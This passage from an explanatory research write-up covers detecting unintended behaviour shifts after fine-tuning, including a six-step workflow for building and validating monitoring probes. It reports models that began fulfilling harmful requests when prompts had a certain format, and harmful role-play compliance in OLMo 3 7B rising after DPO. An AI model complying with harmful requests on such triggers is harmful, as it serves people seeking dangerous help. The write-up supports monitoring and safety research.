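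The researchers also looked for changes without choosing a behaviour first. They computed a behaviour vector for each of several hundred random user prompts, compared these vectors with random training examples, and grouped the prompts and examples that showed similar patterns. One group consisted of harmful requests that the model had begun to fulfil. Other groups reflected changes in style, such as longer greetings and about six times as much bold type.

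According to the paper, this method found the format-triggered compliance. The researchers are more cautious in the web version, where they say they first noticed the behaviour through the unusual format of certain user prompts and don't claim that grouping alone would have found it again. A better example is OLMo 3 7B, where grouping pointed to harmful role-play requests. When the researchers tested those prompts, the rate of harmful responses had risen from 39.3% before DPO to 70.0% after.

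### From a candidate change to a tested probe

A team could combine these methods to find an unexpected change and turn it into something it can monitor:

1. **Discover a candidate.** Train a control model on the same prompts with good answers, using several seeds for both models. Compare their activations on unrelated text, ordinary questions and prompts that resemble the training data. Look for components that fell as well as those that rose.
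2. **Name it.** Read the texts and steered answers, then write a one-sentence definition of the framing and its opposite. Ask someone who hasn't seen the activations to apply the definition to new answers. If they can't, the name is probably wrong or too vague.
3. **Check that it affects behaviour.** Add the direction to the original model and remove it from the fine-tuned one, with random directions for comparison.
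4. **Build a probe.** Collect contrast pairs for the new definition, crossed with style, and fit the probe on the original model.
5. **Test it on new runs.** Fix the layer, tokens and threshold first. Include runs that should show the change, neutral runs, and at least one that changes only style. Have people or a validated judge score the answers independently.
6. **Trace the cause.** Rank the training examples, remove the top ones and retrain. Remove the same number at random in a control run.

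The new runs are essential because a direction can't fail on the run that produced it. If $\Delta$ is a run's average shift and the team uses $\Delta / \lVert \Delta \rVert$ as the direction, the projection shift on the same prompts is

$$\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert} \cdot \Delta = \lVert \Delta \rVert$$

This is positive whatever the training did, even if it only taught the model about cake.

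The number of new runs should grow with the number of candidates. With three runs that show the behaviour and three that don't, a useless probe has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring every run in the first group above every run in the second. If a team tests ten unrelated candidates this way, the chance that at least one succeeds by luck is about 40%. With five runs in each group, that chance falls to about 4%.
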